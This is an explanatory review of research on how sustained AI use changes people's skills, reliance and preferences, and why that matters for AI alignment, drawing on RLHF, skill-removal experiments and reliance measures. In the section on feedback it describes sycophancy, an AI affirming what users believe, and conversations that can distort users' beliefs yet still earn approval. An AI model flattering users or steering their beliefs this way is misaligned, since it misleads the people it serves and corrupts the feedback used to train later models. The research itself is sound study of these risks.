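# How long-term AI use changes people: measuring human adaptation as part of AI alignment

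## What human adaptation to AI is and why alignment depends on it

Human adaptation to AI is a lasting change in a person's skills, habits, reliance, beliefs or values caused by using AI. Examples include a medical student who reads scans better after months with an AI tutor and a translator who can no longer start a draft without a machine version to correct. The term covers both gains and losses, but not effects that end with the session, such as finishing a report in twenty minutes instead of two hours. If the AI system also changes over time in response to its users, for instance because its developers retrain it on user ratings, the process is called co-adaptation.

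Many people now use AI often enough for such change to be plausible. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over repeated sessions, cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported daily use. Researchers in education, psychology and human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have begun to ask how that use affects people. The answer also matters to AI alignment research, which has mostly studied the AI systems themselves.

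### Alignment and the assumption of a fixed human

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want them to. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition in which an aligned AI produces the outcomes its creator or user intends, without undesirable side effects for individuals, groups or society. The review lists six things that "what people want" could mean: instructions, intentions, preferences, the desires a rational and informed person would have, interests, and values. Training often uses preferences because people can express them just by choosing between two answers.

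The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in late 2026, describes three steps. First, developers take a language model that only continues text and train it on good question-and-answer examples until it answers questions. Next, people choose which answers they prefer, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers to practice questions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

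Developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(a person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. The formula has no term for who is choosing, what they can judge, or when in their history with the system they chose. Lambert traces the omission to the origins of reinforcement learning in control engineering, where a given action in a given state earns a fixed reward. Human preferences drift with experience and may shift even within one long labelling session, but the method treats each judgement as independent of the last.

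Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques model human preferences with a single static reward function, although preferences change and AI systems can influence them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that much of the literature still treats alignment as matching people's current preferences.

A parallel assumption, that people's abilities stay the same, rarely appears in print, but people rely on it in practice. A company that counts on expert reviewers to catch errors in AI-written code assumes they will be as good at it next year as they are now. Both assumptions are close to true for an experiment that lasts an afternoon. They become doubtful when the same people use a system for months and developers keep relying on their judgement.

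### Aligning AI to humans and humans to AI

Shen and colleagues made this the centre of a framework they call bidirectional human–AI alignment. "Aligning AI to humans" is the familiar task of putting human values into AI systems. "Aligning humans to AI" is the study of how people adjust their thinking and behaviour to AI, and of how to help them understand, criticise and work with it. Shen and colleagues don't use the second phrase to mean that people should conform to machines, though it can sound that way.

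The framework has four research questions. Two are about AI: which human values alignment research studies and how people specify them, and how developers build those values into systems. The other two are about people. One, on cognitive adaptation, is how people might learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. It covers training courses, explanations of AI decisions, trust, and correcting a person's mental picture of what a system can do. The other, on behavioural adaptation, is how people and societies change what they do as AI advances. It covers ways of working with AI, learning from AI tutors, effects on decisions, creativity and relationships, and responses such as regulation.

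To see how much research each question had attracted, the team searched publications from January 2019 to January 2024 in human–computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. They narrowed 34,213 records to 411 papers, which 13 researchers coded. They found plenty of work on cognitive adaptation, including many studies on explaining an AI's decisions to its users but few on teaching people the general skills needed to use and question AI. Researchers studying collaboration mostly assumed that the assistant was less capable than its user. The team expected that to change, and in many fields it since has. They concluded that the influence of AI on human behaviour, social relationships and society "is essential but remains largely unexplored".

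The search behind that finding ended fourteen months after the release of ChatGPT, too early for long studies of chatbot users to have been published. It also covered computing venues, so it would have missed most studies in psychology or education journals. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) updates the picture to August 2026. Research that follows people's dealings with AI over time is now an active area in psychology, human–computer interaction and the behavioural sciences, but language-model research has hardly joined in, and alignment work still concentrates on risks that can be seen at a single moment. The gap now is that few of the people who train and test models use the existing studies of users.

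Shen and colleagues also set an agenda for co-adaptation. Developers would keep updating AI systems as values shift, and try to forecast those shifts. Researchers would track changes in individual behaviour, relationships and institutions, and build tools that let people check work beyond their own ability. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) similarly proposes that alignment should aim at whole courses of interaction in which human and model behaviour evolve together. Measurement lags behind these proposals. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a workshop at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, still lists how to measure alignment in both directions as an open question.

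People may not notice their own adaptation to AI. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which a user's beliefs shape their questions, the system fits its answers to the user, and those answers shape the next questions. They expect this loop to gradually cause cognitive drift, a change in beliefs, confidence or what a person accepts as adequate evidence, and behavioural drift, a change in what a person delegates, verifies or acts on. The paper proposes a research framework and does not measure how common either kind of drift is. If they are right that users are mostly unaware of the process, surveys that ask people whether AI has changed them will miss much of the change.

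### How human change reaches alignment

People give feedback to the AI systems they use, oversee the systems' work, and are the ones alignment is supposed to benefit. Changes in people can affect alignment through each of these roles.

People provide a smaller share of the feedback used in training than they did for the first chatbots. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent, and developers use AI judges widely. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, has also taken over part of training. Developers still use human judgements, however, and companies treat them as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but less biased than AI ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also describes human feedback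 as still central to the later stages of training.

Feedback can go wrong in two ways. First, a rating given on the spot doesn't measure later effects on the rater. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training on such ratings while ignoring those later effects. Second, using AI may change the raters so that they approve of answers they would once have rejected, and the next model is then trained on their changed preferences. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm what the user says or believes, could involve both problems, because people reward agreement at the time and may come to expect it.

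Evidence for one of these faults does not establish the other. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, or to judge or act in ways that conflict with their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Users evidently can approve of conversations that don't serve their longer-term interests, although the team notes that the ratings may also reflect a robust human wish to defer.

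The analysis did not follow individual users through time, so the ratings do not show that AI use had changed anyone's taste. The share of worrying conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data cannot show whether users changed or different users began to leave feedback.

Oversight depends more on people's abilities than on their tastes, because someone has to notice when an AI-written diagnosis, contract or program is wrong. Denton and colleagues point out that supervising AI requires the same expertise that heavy use may erode or leave undeveloped. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) traces this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", which described how operators who stop practising a task lose the skills they need when the automation fails. AI output is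 also becoming harder to judge, so the gap between systems and their reviewers will widen faster if reviewers' skills decline. But adaptation may also strengthen oversight, since a reviewer who sees thousands of AI drafts may learn where the errors tend to be.

The definition of alignment quoted earlier already covers benefit. If a system does each task as its user intended but leaves the user unable to do something that mattered to them, that loss is an undesirable side effect in the ordinary sense. Denton and colleagues group the possible long-run effects under cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency, and find both benefits and risks under each. For example, using an AI to rehearse a difficult conversation can make a person more confident in the real one.

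The same change can cause harm by every route at once. A programmer might become worse at spotting subtle bugs after two years with a coding assistant. She might then rate buggy code highly because it looks clean, and those ratings would help train the next model. She might also approve faulty changes to her company's software and find it harder to get a job that tests her without the assistant. An AI developer who measured only her satisfaction would miss all three problems.

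### Five quantities

Studies in this area often seem to contradict one another because they measure different things. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) offers a notation for distinguishing what they measure.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example from a programming course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Assigned condition | The form of help the system is set to give, such as full answers, hints or feedback on an attempt | The assistant gives hints and withholds solutions |
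| A | Realized allocation | Which parts of the thinking the person actually does while using the AI | A student plans the program and fixes the errors, and the assistant writes the code |
| Y | Assisted performance | How good the work is while the AI is available | The mark for the finished program |
| K | Unassisted capability | What the person can do with the AI removed, including after a delay and on new problems | The score on a supervised test two weeks later, without the assistant |
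| ΔK | Capability change | K after a period of use minus K before it | The difference between tests before and after the course |

In symbols, with K₀ for capability at the start and K₁ for capability after a period of use,

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Z and A are the easiest pair to confuse. An experimenter can assign Z, for example by giving half a class hints and the other half full answers, but the students decide what to do with that help. One student might click through hints without thinking until the answer is obvious, while another checks a full answer line by line. Fan therefore treats A as a profile over several activities (planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting) rather than a single scale from lazy to diligent.

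Randomly assigning Z shows what a form of help causes, but not what A causes. The popular explanation, that the outcome depends on who did the thinking, is a claim about A, and Fan found that none of the studies she reviewed had randomised A. Students who ask for explanations may learn more because they asked, or because stronger and more motivated students are more likely to ask.

There is still good reason to suspect that A matters. Handing a mental task to an external aid is called cognitive offloading, and people did it with notebooks and calculators long before AI. Whether it reduces learning depends on which task they hand over. Fan draws on research into desirable difficulties, which make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer. Examples include recalling something from memory, monitoring one's own work and correcting one's own errors. An assistant that takes over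 these activities can raise Y while lowering ΔK. But effort alone doesn't guarantee learning. Fan also reports that novices who received only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them.

Another weakness of Y as a sign of human change is that the AI contributes to it. If a company's analysts write better reports this year, the analysts may have improved, or the company may have switched to a better model. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) therefore says that any claim of changed human ability needs periodic tests that isolate the person's contribution. These tests can either remove the AI or give everyone the same fixed model each time. The second design suits jobs in which nobody will work unaided again.

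### The stock–formation gap

Fan uses these quantities to describe a gap in the evidence. She says a person using AI in some field is in the "stock state" if they already have the relevant skill and are using it, and in the "formation state" if they are still acquiring it. A person's state can vary by field and over time, so a senior engineer is in the stock state when fixing familiar code and in the formation state when learning a new programming library.

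The largest datasets on AI use are records of conversations. The largest that Fan describes, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on more than four million of them. These records show what people ask for, roughly how they divide the work with the assistant, and what comes out. About 57 percent of the use recorded in the Index was collaborative, and the other 43 percent was closer to handing the task over. The records contain Y and some rough hints about A, but they lack K₀ and K₁ because no one is tested before or after using the assistant.

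They also skew towards people who are probably already skilled. Fan compared the index's figures on AI use with the educational requirements of 670 US occupations and found a rank correlation of 0.425, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. The measure of AI use averaged 12 to 13 percent in occupations that need a bachelor's degree or more, and below 1 percent in those that need little preparation. Because Fan compared occupations, the results don't show whether the person in a given conversation was an expert or a trainee.

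Controlled experiments do measure ΔK, mostly among students and novices, but they have only a few dozen to about a thousand participants, take place in particular settings and are usually short. The stock–formation gap arises because usage logs show people using existing skills rather than forming new ones, while the studies that do observe skill formation are too small to represent the population. Fan found two exceptions, an adaptive-learning platform and a competitive-programming site, which have both scale and outcome data because tests or ratings were part of the service from the start. General-purpose assistants have no comparable measure, although roughly one in eight conversations on one major platform is about coursework.

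Fan argues that current measures could not detect whether AI is eroding or improving skills across the population. She does not claim that AI is eroding them. Her review found studies by following citations and running targeted searches, so it may have missed some, and most of its usage data come from a single company. Neither limit undermines her main point, because more conversation logs of the same kind would still not show what people can do without the assistant. Fan proposes linking usage records, with consent, to unaided tests of the same people.

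### Deskilling and foregone learning

The claim that AI makes people worse at things can refer to deskilling, which is losing a skill one already had, or to foregone learning, which is gaining less skill than one would have gained without the AI. A study can easily mistake one for the other, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose an experimenter divides students at random into two groups, and both average 60 points on an unaided test. For a term, one group practises with an AI assistant and the other, the control group, practises without it. At the end the AI group scores 90 with the assistant and 64 on an unaided test of equal difficulty. The control group scores 70 unaided. The changes are

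ΔK for the AI group = 64 − 60 = 4

ΔK for the control group = 70 − 60 = 10

Difference = 4 − 10 = −6

Both groups learned, and the AI group learned 6 points less. Nobody lost a skill.

Weaker study designs would have led to different conclusions about the same students. Looking only at assisted work would show a rise from 60 to 90. Testing the AI group before and after, with no control group, would show a gain of 4 points, which researchers might credit to the assistant. Taking the assistant away and comparing 90 with 64 would suggest that the students' skills had fallen by 26 points. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn particularly against that last inference. Performance may fall only because a useful tool is missing, just as a carpenter without a power saw works more slowly without having lost any skill. They also explain that a before-and-after comparison is not enough because people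 who do not use the AI also change through practice, time and experience.

The table shows variations of the example. In every row, each group starts at 60 and the AI group scores 90 with help, so assisted performance does not distinguish the rows.

| AI group, unaided, at the end | Control group at the end | ΔK of AI group | Difference from control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 70 | +4 | −6 | Foregone learning |
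| 55 | 60 | −5 | −5 | Deskilling, with AI use as the likely cause |
| 55 | 55 | −5 | 0 | Skill lost, but no more than without the AI |
| 70 | 70 | +10 | 0 | Normal learning, no effect of the AI |
| 76 | 70 | +16 | +6 | Extra learning with the AI |

A fall from 60 to 55 is deskilling regardless of the control group's scores. The control group is needed to tell whether AI caused the fall, since skills also fade without AI, such as over a summer holiday. The two harms can also occur together. If the AI group had fallen to 55 while the control group rose to 70, the 15-point gap would consist of 5 points lost and 10 never gained.

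Foregone learning is relative to an alternative, which need not be a world without AI. A school that has already decided to use an assistant will want to compare one that gives full answers with one that gives hints. Whether a version looks good or poor can depend on the alternative, so a report of foregone learning means little if the comparison isn't stated.

Trainees may never develop a skill at all if AI takes over the task while they are still learning. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this "never-skilling". It suggests that never-skilling may be harder to detect than deskilling, because an assessment designed to catch decline assumes that the person once had the skill. The paper also notes that there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees yet, so it remains a hypothesis.

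Neither term implies that a change is good or bad. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation. This person has been deskilled, but few would call them worse off. Measurement shows which ability changed and by how much, but whether the change matters has to be judged separately.

### Reliance and dependence

Reliance is acting on an AI's output in a given task, whether or not that is warranted. Dependence is difficulty doing without the AI or regulating one's use of it. Everyday speech and some research treat the two as the same, but a person can be high in one and low in the other. A pharmacist may rely heavily on a checking system, accepting nearly every correct warning, yet have low dependence because they can still work safely on the day it breaks down. A student may be highly dependent on an assistant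 because she cannot begin an essay without one, even though she rewrites every sentence it produces and so relies little on its wording.

Researchers usually measure reliance by comparing a person's decisions with the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes the traditional scoring, which counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. But agreement may be a coincidence. A doctor who gives the same correct diagnosis as the AI may have followed it or may have known the answer anyway. In a newer method, people answer once before they see the advice and once after, so researchers can count how often someone drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one and how often someone keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one. People who score high on both can tell good advice from bad. A single session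 measures reliance only at that time. Adaptation would appear as a lasting change, such as the same person checking less of the advice after six months than in the first week.

Dependence can't be measured against correct answers in this way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on AI companions, contrasts decision-making with emotional support. In decision-making, a user who follows faulty or damaging advice has fairly clearly relied too much. Emotional support has no right answer to compare with a user's behavior, and a threshold based on intensity would require someone to decide how much comfort from an AI is too much. The paper instead looks for signs that use has become compulsive, has crowded out other sources of support, or has reduced the person's autonomy. It calls this overreliance too, although it is closer to dependence as defined above.

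*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, uses "dependence" for reliance on any tool that has become part of a person's routine because it is useful. It reserves "addiction" for a loss of control that persists even when it interferes with other responsibilities or well-being. By that definition, most office workers depend on e-mail without having a problem. Other studies of "AI dependence" may measure different things, so a reader comparing two of them should first check whether they measured how often people use the system, how people cope without it, or whether people have tried to cut down and failed.

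## Testing skills after the AI is taken away

Researchers measure unassisted capability most directly by letting people practise with an AI, taking it away and then testing them. Most of these experiments last less than two hours, so they can detect only the beginnings of the lasting change that counts as adaptation. Unlike studies of conversation logs, they randomly assign who gets the AI, so a difference between the groups on the final test is probably an effect of the AI.

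### The AI-removal test

A complete version has five steps.

1. Everyone takes a pretest without AI, which measures K₀.
2. The researchers assign people at random to practise with AI or without it.
3. Both groups practise on the same material, ideally for the same length of time.
4. The researchers take the AI away.
5. Everyone takes unaided tests, which measure K₁: one at once, one after days or weeks, and one with new kinds of problem.

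An immediate test shows what people can do while the session is fresh in their memory, though irritation at losing a helpful tool may lower their scores. A delayed test shows what they can still do later. New problems show whether they learned a method or only remember particular answers. Experiments rarely include all three.

Some also skip the pretest. If chance has made the groups equal on average at the start, K₀ cancels out:

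difference in ΔK = (K₁ with AI − K₀) − (K₁ without AI − K₀) = K₁ with AI − K₁ without AI

The drawback is that researchers can't tell deskilling from foregone learning, because they don't know whether the AI group fell below its own starting point.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers often express a gap in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread:

effect size = (mean of AI group − mean of control group) / SD of scores

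If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.5 SD means the average member of the AI group scored at about the 31st percentile of the control group. Papers usually also report a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the AI made no difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

The design fails if people in the control group secretly use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had this problem while piloting a study of programmers. In their first pilot, 35 percent of the control group used AI. The second pilot had stricter warnings, but about a quarter of participants still used it. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens.

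### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 US adults, each lasting about fifteen minutes. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems of rising difficulty. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the result by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how well they did.

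On those last three problems, people who had practised with the AI solved an average of 57%, compared with 74% in the control group, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations.

Part of the difference between the groups may come from who was excluded. The team dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. Almost anyone could solve three with the AI's help, so the AI group lost 6 of its 191 members (3 percent), while the control group lost 43 of 163 (26 percent). The comparison therefore left out many of the weakest people in the control group but kept similar people in the AI group.

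Experiment 2, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first tried three easy problems without AI, and the team used the results to decide whom to exclude, removing 11.7 percent of the AI group and 12.9 percent of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest, which was removed at the same time as the AI. The gap shrank to 0.20 SD (p = 0.019), with the AI group scoring 0.71 and the control group 0.77. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group scored 0.78 and the control group 0.85.

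Even after the redesign, the team advised only the control group to use pen and paper and to take its time, and people who had a pen out for practice would have had it ready for the test. The test was also very similar to the practice. One of its three problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice in both fraction experiments, so someone who had worked it out by hand had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer. That advantage reflects a real difference in learning, but it is weak evidence about how people would do on new kinds of problems.

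Experiment 3 used reading passages modelled on the SAT, a US college admissions test. After five practice questions, 168 people answered three more without help. The solve rate was 0.76 in the AI group and 0.89 in the control group, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations.

### Giving up

Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign of low persistence. The AI group skipped significantly more of the test problems in Experiment 1 (0.20 vs. 0.11) and Experiment 3 (0.08 vs. 0.01). In Experiment 2, the difference was small and not significant (0.10 vs. 0.07, p = 0.24).

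A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so skipping also lowers the solve rate. In Experiment 1, the AI group's solve rate was 17 percentage points lower. Skipping accounts for 9 of those points and wrong answers for the other 8. In Experiment 2, skipping and wrong answers each account for half of the 6-point gap. So about half of the shortfall in the fraction experiments comes from problems that people skipped, and nobody knows how many of those they could have solved.

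Liu and colleagues suggest that people may give up because their own pace seems slow after getting answers in seconds, which would make asking for help again more tempting. They also suggest that people may have missed the chance to find out what they can do alone. The experiments tested neither explanation. Participants had little to gain by persisting, and might have tried harder for a grade or a salary.

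The experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so the effect might be gone by the next day. People don't forget how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes, so the experiments probably measured a loss of practice and effort. Longer studies would be needed to show whether this grows into a loss of skill over months.

### A classroom, a programming library and a 45-day wait

Other trials found losses on more demanding material. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of chatbots with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. Students who practised with a chatbot resembling ordinary ChatGPT scored 48 percent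 higher than the control group on the practice problems, but 17 percent lower than the control group on a later exam without the chatbot.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4, and today's models are much better at mathematics. A better model gives more reliable answers to copy and better explanations, so the effect may now be larger or smaller.

Shen and Tamkin studied programmers learning Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The main study had 52 participants, 26 in each group, though secondary accounts give varying sample sizes. It came after four pilots with 186 people in total. None of the 52 had used Trio before. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior engineers, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

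Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, which an assistant based on GPT-4o could complete on request. They knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone took the quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 0.74 SD lower (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 percent, but their reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percent. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

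The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and explaining faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it matters directly for oversight, because people who review AI-written code need debugging skills most.

These tests came soon after practice, but Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, waited 45 days before giving 120 undergraduates a surprise test on material about AI. Half had studied it with ChatGPT and half without. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85, according to the news site ScienceAlert. A bad mood after losing the tool can't explain a gap six weeks later. Still, one small trial on one topic is weak evidence for a general claim about memory.

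### Gains and null results

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped students. The researchers gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the US 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned students to work with or without AI, and proctors watched both groups. Everyone then took a short test unaided. About a week later, the students returned for a second test and another essay, again without AI.

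Students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test (p = 0.021). Fan, writing before the paper's latest version, gives 0.27. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead on the test (p = 0.068) and 0.24 SD ahead on the quality of the unaided essay (p = 0.083). Neither later result is statistically significant, so the evidence for a lasting gain is weaker than for an immediate one.

Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains 17 to 22 percent of the immediate gain. Excluding students who admitted a violation reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so rule-breaking did not inflate the smaller gain measured then.

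About 30 percent of the students who could use AI did not. Comparing only the users with the control group would lose the benefit of random assignment, because keener or weaker students may be more likely to use AI. Contractor and Reyes therefore compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't. To estimate the effect of actual use, they divide the effect of access by the amount access increased use. Access raised first-test scores by 7.2 percentage points, and dividing by roughly 0.7 gives about 10 points for students who used AI because they were given access.

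*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read an e-mail from an imaginary boss, worked out from a report what was wrong with a business and proposed a solution. GPT-4.1 raised scores by 1.24 SD for people with less education and by 0.83 SD for people with more. Everyone then answered questions about the same case without AI. Among people with less education, those who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher than those who hadn't, a significant difference. Among people with more education, the difference was 0.07 SD and not significant.

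The researchers call this "carry over" rather than "learning" because the questions came immediately afterward and were about the case people had just worked on. The gain came entirely from an open question about the root cause of the problem. People could have answered it by remembering the AI's diagnosis, without getting better at diagnosing other businesses.

Fan also describes a 117-person trial led by a different researcher named Fan. In that trial, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or how well they applied what they learned to new problems.

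| Experiment | Task | Unaided test | AI group compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Fractions | Minutes later | −0.45 SD, probably inflated |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Fractions | Minutes later | −0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Reading | Minutes later | −0.42 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | School mathematics | Later exam | Marks 17% lower |
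| Shen and Tamkin | New code library | Minutes later | −0.74 SD |
| Barcaui | Material about AI | 45 days later | 1.1 points lower out of 10 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Unfamiliar topic | Minutes later; one week later | +0.28 SD; +0.21 SD |
| Cruces and colleagues | Business problem | Minutes later | +0.17 SD with less education; +0.07 SD with more |

The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. People get better at fractions by calculating, and copying an answer skips the calculation. Students new to gene editing can learn a good deal from reading a clear explanation, which is what they most often asked the AI for. But Barcaui's students were also learning about a topic, and they did worse with ChatGPT.

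The experiments also differed in time and rewards. Contractor and Reyes's students spent about 33 minutes on the task whether or not they used AI, whereas Shen and Tamkin asked people to hurry. Participants could earn more by doing well on the unaided questions at Middlebury and in Argentina, but not in the fraction experiments. None of these experiments varied such features separately, so we can only guess how they affected the results.

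The table over-represents losses because it contains the best-known experiments. Contractor and Reyes pooled 24 estimates from 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. But many experiments in this literature test systems designed for teaching, so the average is a poor estimate of an ordinary chatbot's effect.

### Assisted scores as a forecast

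An employer or teacher who sees only assisted work may still want to predict what someone could do alone. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested how well such predictions work. They gave 124 US graduates puzzles that involved ordering six objects according to five rules. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that never made a mistake. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the participant's score by a fraction of a point.

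The team then used each person's speed in the middle phase, in correct placements per minute, to predict their speed in the last phase. For people who had asked for help, the prediction was on average 0.22 higher than their actual speed of 3.42. For people who hadn't, it was 0.15 too low. Assisted scores overstated later unaided ones by about 6 percent. That error is modest, in a setting where each request gave away only one object.

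The error can be much larger when the AI gives complete answers. In the Turkish school, the chatbot group had much better practice marks than the control group but did worse on the exam.

Wu and colleagues also assigned the price of help at random. In the final phase, people who had been offered help at a low price were as accurate as everyone else, but they took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had access. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

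Asking people how much AI has helped them is an unreliable substitute for a test. In Contractor and Reyes's study, control students guessed that AI would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, but the measured effect was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use AI came close, guessing 3.0. Shen and Tamkin's participants also had some sense of AI's effect, since those without it reported learning more.

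### Hints against answers

Bastani and colleagues also gave a third group of students a chatbot that used the same model but gave hints written with teachers' input instead of solutions. These students scored 127 percent higher than the control group on practice problems, but about the same on the exam. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but they produced no detectable extra learning.

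Comparing the two chatbots gives stronger evidence about design than any comparison between a group with AI and a group without it. Both chatbots used GPT-4, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to them (in the terms used earlier, they randomised Z), so the difference in exam marks comes from how the developers set up the help.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers tried to steer learners who were using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering learners towards doing more of the work themselves raised later test scores.

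- Bastani and colleagues' hint version beat the ordinary chatbot by 0.18 SD.
- A requirement to take notes added 0.13 to 0.14 SD in an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues.
- Written guidance on how to use the AI added 0.22 SD in a study by Gallegos.
- A structured sequence of prompts added 0.78 SD in a study by Hou and colleagues.

In the other two studies, it made no detectable difference. Bassner and colleagues found that students learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from ordinary ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance, which led them to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

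AI-written hints can help people learn. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with ChatGPT-written help, tutor-written help or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help. Learning gains did not differ significantly between the ChatGPT and tutor groups, so this isn't evidence that ChatGPT's help was better.

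An AI can also let the learner do the whole task and then give feedback. Fan describes a trial in which Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI assessed their attempts and gave guidance. Participants improved by 0.98 SD, a larger gain than in any experiment in the table.

### Does it matter who does the thinking?

Fan counts three studies that randomised Z but none that randomised A. The evidence for the idea that results depend on who did the thinking therefore comes mostly from comparing people who chose to use the same AI in different ways.

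Nearly all of those comparisons show the same pattern. In Experiment 2 of Liu and colleagues, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and their solve rate on the test was 0.65. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification had a solve rate of 0.76, about the same as the control group's 0.77.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants and grouped people by six patterns of AI use. Average quiz scores ranged from 24 to 39 percent in the three groups that left the coding or debugging to the AI, and from 65 to 86 percent in the three that asked about concepts or made sure they understood the code. Each group had only two to seven people.

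At Middlebury, students who had the AI write for them handed in essays rated 1.50 SD above the control group's. A week later, their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. Fewer than ten students, 9 percent of AI users, had used the AI this way. In Argentina, Cruces and colleagues looked at people who had asked for a lot of help. Those who spent longer than average on the task did much better on the unaided questions than those who finished quickly, although both groups had submitted equally good work with the AI.

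None of this rules out self-selection. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference on the pretest between people who later asked for hints and people who asked for answers, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it measured ability coarsely and motivation poorly. The 12 percent of the AI group who reported not using the assistant had a solve rate of 0.89, well above the control group's 0.77. Neither group had used AI, so the AI can't have caused the difference. The people who turned down easy answers were probably already more able or more determined. If so, the same traits probably explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

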